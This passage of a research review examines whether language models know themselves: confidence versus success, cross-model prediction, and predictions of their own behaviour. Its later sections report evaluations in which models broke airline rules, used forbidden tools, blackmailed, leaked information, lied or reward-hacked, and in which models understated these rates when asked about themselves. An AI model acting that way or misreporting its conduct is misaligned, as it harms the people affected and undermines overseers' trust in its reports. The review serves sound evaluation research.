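Models can give conflicting probabilities in separate prompts even when no action is involved. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future stock returns, one question per session. In one case, the probabilities for two adjacent ranges were 0.40 and 0.38, but the probability for the combined range was 0.82 instead of 0.78. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make such inconsistencies ten times larger. Some of the bets that Pal and colleagues counted as inconsistent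 may therefore follow from a new estimate the model formed in the betting prompt. Asking for the probability again alongside the bet would show how many do.

The same model can also be consistent in one task and inconsistent in another. GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence, and it was among the most consistent models when users challenged its answers, yet it often bet against its stated beliefs. Betting on Metaculus questions requires a model to make a forecast about the world and compare it with a price, while the other two tasks only require it to assess its own answer.

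Differences between models are large but hard to predict. Pal and colleagues found that better calibrated models were only slightly more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17 across their experiments, but they tested only seven models, too few for a reliable estimate. The evidence on whether reasoning improves consistency is mixed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that gpt-oss-20b's moves in a grid puzzle matched its estimated beliefs better after it had reasoned. In Kumaran's study, verbal confidence was more closely related to the model's decision than to correctness, and the difference was about as large in reasoning models as in the others.

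## Separating self-knowledge from general knowledge of difficulty

A model can accurately forecast whether it will answer correctly without knowing anything about itself. Almost any language model will name the capital of France correctly and get an obscure footballer's date of birth wrong, so a model that predicts these results for itself will score well. Two measures of the same model can also agree because both depend on how hard the question looks. To find self-knowledge, an evaluator has to isolate self-specific information, meaning information about this model beyond what is true of language models in general.

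Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe features of questions that predict errors regardless of what the model knows. For example, guessing gets about half of two-option questions right, and some answer keys are incomplete, so correct answers count as errors. One key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field. Seo and colleagues also include subject, since a predictor can do well just by learning that a model is weak in history. Subject is a less clear case because, if other models are strong in history, the weakness is a fact about this model, though it doesn't help predict which history questions the model will get wrong.

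Confidence follows general difficulty quite closely. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulty of contest mathematics problems for a model as the share of seven other models that failed them. It also measured how often the model's answer changed when the problem was reworded. This instability had an average correlation with difficulty of 0.56 on one problem set and 0.53 on another. Among problems the model had solved, the correlations were still 0.55 and 0.42. A model that solves a problem once may not always solve it, so part of the remaining correlation may reflect the model's own success rate.

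### Three controls for difficulty

In cross-prediction, one model forecasts another's success on the same questions. Suppose model A forecasts its own success with an AUROC of 0.80, and model B forecasts A's success with 0.75. A might know something about itself, or it might just be better at judging difficulty. The evaluator therefore also needs both models' forecasts of B's success. If A forecasts B's success with 0.78 and B forecasts its own with 0.73, A is 0.05 better on both targets, and neither model has an advantage in predicting itself. The self-advantage is each model's score on itself minus the other model's score on it, averaged over the two models, which here is (0.05 − 0.05)/2 = 0.

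Researchers often train both the target model and another model on the target's past results. The other model can then learn that the target is weak in history, for example. So even if the target predicts its own results no better than the other model does, the forecasts may still contain information specific to the target. The tie suggests only that the target had no useful access to itself beyond what an outsider could learn. The same comparison works for predictions of behaviour, where *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such access and *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) put the target's advantage at about one percentage point.

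Another control uses other models' average success as a baseline. Suppose a model's forecasts correlate 0.40 with its own success and 0.50 with other models' average success, which itself correlates 0.80 with the model's success. The partial correlation measures how closely the forecasts follow the model's success once the baseline is held constant:

(0.40 − 0.50 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.80²)) = 0 / 0.52 = 0

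The forecasts add no information about this model beyond the general difficulty of the questions, although their correlation of 0.40 with its success could be mistaken for self-knowledge. If that correlation had been 0.50, the partial correlation controlling for difficulty would have been 0.19.

The baseline needs to come from enough models. With only a few, noise might reduce the 0.50 to 0.40 and the 0.80 to 0.64. The partial correlation would then be 0.20 instead of 0, even though the forecasts are the same. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, add that even a positive value that isn't caused by noise does not establish self-knowledge, because the forecasts may reflect features of the questions that this group of models misses.

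A value of zero can also be misleading if models hardly differ. When Blandfort and Pawar compared models' accuracy across exam subjects, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so there was almost no model-specific variation for self-knowledge to predict. Models can differ more on individual questions than on whole subjects.

The difficulty controls in Ackerman's delegation game include some models' guesses at how many college-educated people would know the answer, but not other models' accuracy on the same questions. The link between delegating a question and having earlier answered it wrong may therefore partly reflect how hard the question is for language models in general.

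The last control is to remove questions on which all models agree. In a set of 100 questions, for example, every model might get the same 40 right and the same 40 wrong, while the model being tested gets half of the other 20 right. If it forecasts a 0.9 chance of success on the first group, 0.1 on the second and 0.5 on the rest, its AUROC is 0.98 on the full set. Its AUROC is only 0.5 on the 20 questions on which models differ, which are the only ones where information specific to the model could have helped.

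### Twenty models on six benchmarks

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 items each, covering general knowledge (SQuAD), exam questions (MMLU-Pro), legal contracts (LegalBench), mathematics (MATH and the harder Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode).

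Most items came with optional help, such as a passage containing the answer or a worked solution without its last line. For the forecast, each model saw the question without the help and predicted, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly. For the later judgment, the researchers showed a model the help, told it that its answer with the help had been correct, and asked whether it could have answered correctly without the help. This differs from judging whether a finished answer is correct, because the model is judging whether it needed the help. LegalBench had no later judgment.

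Two models that rank questions in the same order can still give different answers if one answers yes more often. If the first answers yes to the easiest 80% of questions and the second to the easiest 40%, the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that each answer comes from a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and that a model answers yes when the score is above its own threshold, then estimates the correlation between the hidden scores. In this example it would be 1, because the second model never answers yes when the first answers no.

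Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models and applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could produce all the correlations. If one factor explains most of the variation, the models share a ranking of the questions and differ mainly in their thresholds for answering yes. To see how large the factors would be by chance, the researchers shuffled each model's answers across questions 100 times without changing how often it answered yes.

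They ran the same analysis on the models' actual successes and correlated the main confidence factor with the main performance factor. They repeated this on contested questions, meaning those that 10% to 90% of models answered correctly and 10% to 90% of models said they could answer. The table shows the results for forecasts.

| Benchmark | Variance explained by first factor | Variance explained by second factor | Confidence–performance correlation, all questions | Confidence–performance correlation, contested questions |
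|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| SciCode | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

On SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, the first factor was much larger than the second and well above chance, which is consistent with a shared sense of difficulty. Moran and Whiting suspect that the second factor is partly an artefact of models that answer yes, or no, to nearly every question, because their correlations are hard to estimate. LegalBench fits this explanation less well, because its two factors are almost the same size.

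The factor model failed on mathematics and programming. The factors were barely larger than chance would produce, and on Omni-MATH and SciCode some explained a negative share of the variance, which is impossible if the bell-curve assumption holds. Moran and Whiting treat the factor results on all three reasoning benchmarks as purely exploratory, so they can't show whether models share a sense of difficulty in those subjects.

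The later judgments had much the same factor structure as the forecasts, but this is weak evidence that the two agree, because the dominant factor in each could rank the questions differently. On SQuAD, the main factor in the later judgments correlated only 0.29 with performance, compared with 0.59 for the forecasts. On contested MATH questions, the correlation was 0.34 for the later judgments and zero for the forecasts.

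Removing the questions that models agreed on reduced the correlation between forecasts and performance on every benchmark. Part of this drop would have occurred even if confidence were equally informative across all questions, because narrowing the range of difficulty lowers a correlation. The paper describes a SQuAD sample of 1,000 questions but reports 1,015 remaining after the filter, so it is unclear how many were removed.

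### Whether the more confident model does better

The study's most direct test of self-specific information is pairwise calibration, which checks whether the more confident of two models is also the more successful. Let C be a model's forecast (1 for yes, 0 for no) and S its result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For models A and B, the test compares C_A − C_B with S_A − S_B across questions. The covariance between these differences splits into four parts:

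cov(C_A, S_A) + cov(C_B, S_B) − cov(C_A, S_B) − cov(C_B, S_A)

The first two parts measure how well each model's forecasts follow its own success, and the last two measure how well they follow the other model's success. Pairwise calibration is therefore a form of cross-prediction. If both models' forecasts reflect only how hard the questions are for everyone, the four parts roughly cancel.

Moran and Whiting scored the differences with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The averages of 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH are small but above chance. To estimate the values that unshared self-knowledge would produce, they shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping its forecasts paired with its results. The shuffled data gave much higher values than the real data on every benchmark except MATH, so most of what the forecasts predicted was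 common to both models.

Even the small remainder may have little to do with particular questions. A weak model that usually answers no and usually fails will produce a positive tau when paired with a strong model that usually answers yes. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, tau fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH. A model's general weakness is still self-specific information, but it does not help the model choose between two questions.

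On MATH, the signal came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, which had a median tau of 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models or two non-reasoning models showed no significant signal. The reasoning models often solved the problem before replying, so their replies were not true forecasts.

### Training models to predict each other's success

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used a finer measure of confidence, the probability that a trained model assigned to the word "yes" when predicting whether a given model would be right. They collected models' answers to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, had another model mark them, and trained the predictors on about 10,000 of the marked results. Some predictors saw only the question, while others also saw the answer.

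When predictors saw only the question, a trained Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and a trained Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Always predicting success would have been about as accurate, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. The AUROCs are more informative, at 0.747 for Llama's predictions about itself and 0.753 for Qwen's predictions about Llama.

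When the predictors also received the answer, Qwen had an AUROC of 0.875 on Llama's answers, while Llama had 0.788 on the same answers. Qwen is the stronger model and more likely to answer correctly, so it can judge Llama's answers better than Llama can.

Training might have hidden some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also had five untrained models predict one another's correctness. The average AUROC was 0.685 for self-prediction and 0.694 for cross-prediction. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models.

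General knowledge drawn from several models also gave better predictions than a model's own record. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, and eight other copies on the results of one model each. The shared copy's AUROC was 0.041 higher on average. In a version given the question and the chosen option, hiding the name of the model that had answered lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

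### Two models with different pretraining data

Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2022 and interpreted the results more favourably. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A was pretrained on a high-quality dataset repeated four times, and model B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own success on trivia questions.

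On test questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, each gave higher forecasts to the questions it got right itself.

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average forecast | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's average forecast | 0.409 | 0.477 |

The differences of about 0.06 show that the forecasts contained some information specific to the model making them. Each model could have learned this from its graded answers, for example by picking up which topics it tended to get right. So in a second experiment, the researchers trained both models on A's results and, separately, on B's. The two models predicted A's success equally well (AUROC 0.863), but B predicted its own success better than A did (0.872 against 0.846).

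The self-advantage can be calculated from both studies' published AUROCs for predictors that saw only the question. The first model named in each row is the first target.

| Models | Own minus other's AUROC, first target | Own minus other's AUROC, second target | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, A and B | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.013 |
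| Xiao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | −0.032 | 0.042 | 0.005 |

The two studies reached different conclusions from nearly the same result. All four averages are positive, but the later study used about 3,500 test questions, so the sampling error of each AUROC is roughly 0.01. A real advantage of about 0.01 would be consistent with both studies' results, but the later study's results are also consistent with no advantage.

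### Whether yes-or-no answers are too coarse

A defender of self-knowledge could reply to Moran and Whiting that a single yes or no discards too much of a forecast. It does lose some information. If confidence is normally distributed, splitting it at the median keeps about 80% of its correlation with another variable, and splitting it so that 90% of answers are yes keeps less than 60%. The pairwise test can lose more, because two models with confidence of 0.95 and 0.60 would both answer yes, which hides the difference between them.

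Moran and Whiting also found information in the models' written explanations that their yes-or-no answers left out. On LegalBench, a simple classifier that counted features such as hedging words in the question and Gemini Flash's explanation predicted the model's success with an AUROC of 0.79. Gemini Flash's own answers, averaged over 20 repetitions, scored 0.47. But features of the question alone scored 0.66, and Moran and Whiting did not test whether the explanations predicted Gemini Flash's success better than other models' success.

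Averaging a model's repeated answers gives a finer-grained forecast, but it did not reveal much self-knowledge. In six of seven tests, the average of one answer from every model predicted a model's success better than the average of that model's own 20 answers. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 with the group average and 0.62 with its own. The group average has an advantage, though, because it cancels individual models' errors and includes answers from stronger models.

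Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the reply in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its internal state at the end of the question, before it answered, and compared them with probes that read other models' internal states. The probes that read the model's own state were not reliably better on full question sets. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, which could have hidden an advantage.

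Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In their main analysis, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the model's own state gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons but in none of the mathematical ones. They suggest that factual success depends on what a particular model has memorised, while mathematical difficulty depends more on the structure of the problem.

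The advantage on factual questions was small. With a 32-billion-parameter model added to the comparison, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on two of the three factual sets and less consistent on the third. Judging by the published figures, the probe with the largest advantage on trivia had an AUROC of only about 0.53, against 0.50 for the best outside probe. The selection of questions also handicaps the outside probe, because anything the other model's state encodes about its own success is now misleading about the first model's. This handicap exists only if internal states contain model-specific information, so the result still supports the claim that they do, but exaggerates how useful that information is.

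The reply is therefore partly right, because finer measures do find traces of self-specific information about factual recall, and "no signs" is too strong a conclusion. But coarse answers do not explain most of the result, since token probabilities also gave at most a tiny self-advantage. The probes show only that the information exists inside the model, which may not use it when stating a forecast. Xiao and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues worked with open models of up to 72 billion parameters, while Moran and Whiting's frontier models mostly gave single yes-or-no answers. A better test of the reply would use graded forecasts from frontier models on contested questions and hold other models' success constant.

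## Comparing predicted behaviour with observed behaviour

An evaluator can check a model's prediction about its own behaviour without an answer key by putting the model in the described situation and observing what it does. The test uses a separate conversation because the model could otherwise act to match its prediction. The prediction may concern a single response, such as whether the next number the model gives will be even, or a rate, such as how often it will abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

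The two main studies reached nearly opposite results. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own single responses and found that they did so better than other models could. Blandfort and Pawar asked models that were mostly not trained for self-prediction how often they would behave in certain ways, and found almost nothing in the answers specific to the model giving them.

### Training models to predict single responses

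Binder and colleagues asked models to predict simple properties of their own responses, such as the second character, whether the response began with a vowel, or whether it was the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers used six datasets for training and six others for testing. For example, a model might be trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions, then tested on predicting the second character of the next animal in a list.

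Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own responses about as well as always guessing the most common response would. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples that paired a hypothetical question with a property of the model's actual response. GPT-4o's average accuracy on the test datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of that gain may come from a greater willingness to answer, since models refused about half of the hypothetical questions before fine-tuning and refusals counted as wrong.

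To test for self-specific information, they also trained models on each other's responses.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

On average, the two models predicted their own behaviour about 15 percentage points more accurately than another model did. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 points.

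This advantage is much clearer than any found for success forecasts. The choice of task probably helps to explain it, because self-knowledge is more useful where models behave differently. Models largely agree on which questions are hard, but the animal a model names next is fairly arbitrary, and the researchers picked datasets on which models respond differently.

The trained models also predicted how their responses vary. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On this task, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own responses, but only to 21.3 after cross-prediction training. The training examples contained only each model's most likely response, so they gave no direct information about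 the alternatives. Llama's advantage was less clear on other properties, such as which of several options it would choose.

Binder and colleagues also further trained their self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it responded to other prompts. The new training included no hypothetical questions, so a model relying on a memorised record of its behaviour should have kept predicting its old responses. On prompts where the response had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

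### Self-simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues propose that the models predict themselves by self-simulation. If asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model would internally work out the word it would have written, "Fuji", and then answer "u". The same process would produce both the response and the prediction, so a change in one would carry over to the other. The researchers did not examine the models' internals, so this remains a hypothesis.

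The models' failures fit the idea that they predict their behaviour by simulating it, since a model can hardly simulate a whole story or film review before writing its first token. The models did not beat the baseline of always guessing the most common response when asked to predict the main character's name, the review's sentiment or the length of a reply.

Models also had no advantage over other models trained on their behaviour in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o trained on Llama's reactions reached 76.5%. Both were well above the 50% baseline, so the behaviour was predictable, but Llama's accuracy gives no evidence that it used information GPT-4o could not learn from examples.

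Training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour did little to improve its results on other tests of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, the self-trained model scored 0.48 overall, while a control version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49. The score improved only on a token-prediction task that closely resembles the training, from 0.26 to 0.41. The self-trained model was also no better than the control at hiding its abilities on request.

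In earlier experiments, most models also failed to predict whether their answer to a question would be correct. Self-simulation would explain this too, because a model that can work out what it would answer still has to judge whether that answer is right. Skill at predicting behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting success.

### Whether similarity explains the advantage

A model could predict its own behaviour better than other models can just by drawing on tendencies it shares with similar models, because it resembles itself more closely than any other model does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises this objection to the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama, which differ in many ways. Its experiment used 21 open models without extra training, including versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in their random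 starting values.

Researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences. For the prompted measure, they asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of presentation. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

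Song and colleagues found that models' answers when prompted did not predict their own direct preferences, measured from the probabilities they assigned, better than other models' answers did. The correlation between a model's answers and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25, and the answers of very similar models predicted those preferences about as well. After controlling for how similar two models' direct preferences were, the correlation was slightly higher between unrelated models than within a single model. The result was similar when models chose between two possible next words, even in strings of random words with no correct continuation.

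One weakness of the experiment as a test of self-knowledge is that the prompts asked about English rather than about the model. A model with perfect access to its own probabilities might rightly ignore them when asked which sentence is grammatical. Song and colleagues also did not test models trained to predict themselves, so their results show that similarity needs to be controlled for, but not that it produced the 15-point advantage. The experiment with GPT-4o's changed behaviour comes close to the control they want, because the versions before and after the change are very similar. The predictions fit the later version better, although the scoring covered only prompts on which the two versions differ.

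Even if the advantage is real, it may not be introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than that of other models, and attributes this to a model's access to its learned abstractions. But it argues that these results do not show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes information.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Self-simulation might fail this standard, since running the original prompt takes an outsider about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question. In their experiments, models were no better at inferring their own temperature (the setting that controls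 how random their output is) than at inferring other models'.

*The Quine Test* (2026), which studies how much of a model's behaviour its own description preserves, also found little difference between self and cross conditions in its preregistered tests. The pooled gap was at most 0.013 when the test supplied an answer key.

### Predicting rates in nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often a behaviour occurs in each of several conditions. In the pushback evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons when a user insists on another option. A model might give way often in law and rarely in physics. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model therefore scores well if it predicts higher rates where the behaviour is more common,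 and scores zero if it predicts the same rate everywhere.

The study covered nine evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low.

A model that gives way on 6 of 20 questions might have a true rate of 20% or 40%. For each combination of model and evaluation, the researchers therefore used simulation to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations because the behaviour was constant or too noisy to rank.

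The central control replaces "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general". If a model draws on knowledge of itself, this change should make its answers less accurate as predictions of its own behaviour. A second control averages the other models' predictions about themselves. The table shows average correlations with the target model's behaviour.

| Information in the question | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models, asked about themselves |
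|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Predictions improved when the exact items were shown, but not when the question asked about the model itself. With the items shown, the generic question scored 0.03 higher than the self question (95% interval from 0.10 higher to 0.03 lower).

The 0.35 figure is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors. It is fairer to compare one model's answers at a time with every model's behaviour. When the items were shown, the answers correlated 0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

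A model might also answer the generic question by imagining itself. To test this, the researchers rewrote the test description in the third person for the six smaller models, leaving only the test items unchanged. With this wording, asking about the model itself gave a correlation of 0.37, and asking about AI in general gave 0.38.

Giving models a record of their behaviour in other conditions raised the correlation between their predicted and observed behaviour from 0.04, with only a description, to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted the models' behaviour from the same records, so the models had no advantage in using records of their own behaviour.

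Models hardly differ in which exam subjects they find hard, so a null result there means little. For each evaluation, the researchers estimated the share of reliable variation specific to each model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The share was only about 0.10 for reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points) but about 0.97 for breaking an airline's rules, so some evaluations had plenty of model-specific behaviour to predict.

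The predictions contain small traces of self-specific information. With other models' average behaviour held constant, predictions made with the items shown had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour. Most of this correlation came from pushback and from demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, though it could also come from reading the items well. When predicting from a description, the frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller models (a difference of 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17), but the interval allows for a modest improvement.

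### Predicting behaviour in agent tasks

Four of the nine evaluations tested the model as an agent. Two of them used the same setting, in which the model served an airline's customers under a policy of about 1,300 words and a simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade. One measured how often the model made a forbidden change, and the other measured how often it transferred the customer to a human. A third evaluation measured how often models used a forbidden tool under mounting pressure. The fourth used scenarios in which an agent could blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die.

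| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models, asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making changes the airline forbids | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Handing the customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Using a forbidden tool | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

These correlations are for predictions the models made when shown the test material. In both airline evaluations, the correlation was 0.20 higher when the question was about the model itself, as would be expected if models had self-knowledge. But each correlation rests on only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves predicted the behaviour about as well or better. The models also saw only the opening state of each task, so they may have failed to foresee how a long interaction would develop, rather than how they would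 react to it.

When given a description of the situation and asked how often they would use a forbidden tool, all the models answered 0% in every condition. But in the scored combinations, the models used it about 42% of the time on average. When asked about AI agents in general, the models gave graded answers that partly matched the measured rates, so they had relevant knowledge that the question about their own behaviour did not bring out.

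In the blackmail, leaking and death scenarios, testing a model on newly written scenarios predicted its behaviour better than asking it what it would do. The researchers had another model write the new scenarios from a short description, ran each model on them, and used the results as predictions. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with behaviour on the original scenarios. But the method's average correlation across all nine evaluations was only 0.14, so it is not a dependable substitute for asking.

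### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did change the level of its predictions. Blandfort and Pawar compared the self and generic questions on the six evaluations in which a higher rate means worse behaviour. Predicted rates were 15 percentage points lower for the self question than for the generic one. The difference was 9 points when the model could also see the test items. For exam accuracy, where a higher rate is better, the self question raised the prediction by 7 points.

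The table shows the average error in percentage points, predicted minus measured, when models had only a description.

| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Making changes the airline forbids | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
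| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | −33 | −17 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 |

The generic question usually reduced the understatement, but on reward hacking it turned a nearly correct average into a large overestimate. Across all nine evaluations, the mean absolute error was slightly larger for the generic question (0.27 versus 0.25). Switching to the generic question therefore removes much of the favourable bias but does not make individual predictions more accurate.

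The scored combinations also exclude models that never misbehaved. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took none of the harmful actions in the blackmail, leaking and death scenarios, so a prediction of 0% would have been right. Including such models would reduce the average understatement. The researchers added the comparison of self and generic levels after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings, which they specified in advance.

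### Why training moves the target

Models might lack this kind of self-knowledge only because nobody has trained them on records of their own answers. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way. They showed each model a few sample questions and asked, "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?", using the model's own measured rate as the correct response.

In the test, models predicted how much more often they endorse a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. This difference varies a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI is little help in predicting it. Training improved all four models' predictions of their own difference. For Gemma 4 31B, the correlation between predicted and observed differences rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

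Training adjusts the same weights that produce a model's behaviour, so the model may end up describing how it used to behave. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar describe the same lag in Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviour shifted most, but their published figures show the opposite (0.74 with the old behaviour and 0.93 with the new), so the two numbers may have been swapped.

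One remedy would be to measure the trained model again, retrain it on the new record, and repeat until its behaviour stops changing. Gemma nearly reached that point after one round because its behaviour hardly changed. At a minimum, the evaluator should score a trained model against fresh measurements. Binder and colleagues accounted for the change in behaviour when they trained other models to predict the self-trained model's responses instead of the original model's.

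Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After training, the correlation between Gemma's reports about its own demographic bias and its observed bias rose by 0.41. The correlation for a prediction based only on other models' behaviour also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as a gain in self-knowledge. Reports about exam accuracy and pushback did not improve consistently across the four models.

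### Why the two studies can both be right

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models with the method Binder and colleagues used, then tested them on both kinds of prediction. Each cell gives the results before and after training.

| Model | Accuracy in predicting single responses | Correlation for rates, from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8%, 73.6% | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2%, 70.2% | 0.13, 0.20 |
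| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9%, 64.7% | 0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2%, 71.4% | 0.02, 0.04 |

In a replication with newer models, training on single responses worked again but hardly affected predictions of rates. The replication compared models before and after training, but not with other models trained on the same responses. It therefore confirms that models can learn to predict their own behaviour, but not that they predict it better than other models can.

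Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for the split. When a model reads a prompt, its internal state already contains information about its likely response, and training only has to connect that information to the prediction. A rate over many situations depends on how the model would react to each one, so no single internal state contains it, and training can only teach it as a fact about a particular family of questions. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not examine internal states.

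The explanation fits less well for predictions made with the test items shown, because the model considers one item at a time and could simulate its response. Training on single responses raised the correlation for these predictions from 0.45 to 0.50 in Llama but lowered it from 0.40 to 0.33 in DeepSeek. However, many of these items involve more than a short reply. Both studies tested pushback, which requires a model to predict its answer, the user's objection and its own reaction, and neither found a clear self-advantage there.

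The controls also test different things. The 15-point advantage must come from something beyond the habits that a second model learned from the target's responses. The generic question, which doesn't use those responses, tests whether an untrained model's answer about itself contains anything beyond what it would say about AI systems in general. A model could fail the generic-question test before training and still show an advantage over the second model afterward.

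Models do seem able to report some of their trained tendencies. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites experiments in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Song and colleagues suggest that a similar result with models trained to write insecure code may show less self-knowledge than it appears to, because the models' original training text may already have linked such code with descriptions of it. Either way, reporting a strong tendency is easier than ranking the conditions in which it appears.

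Blandfort and Pawar also asked models to predict their exam accuracy by subject, using the same subjects as for the pushback and reward-hacking predictions. With the items shown, the average correlations were 0.43 for accuracy, 0.37 for pushback and 0.29 for reward hacking. Their data could be used to test whether the models that predict their accuracy well also predict their behaviour well, but the published results can't, because they average over either models or evaluations.

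### Personality questionnaires and shared conversations

Researchers have also given models personality questionnaires and compared their answers with their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that the answers did not reliably predict behaviour. This may be partly because the questionnaires measure broad traits such as agreeableness, which are weak predictors of what a model will do in a specific task.

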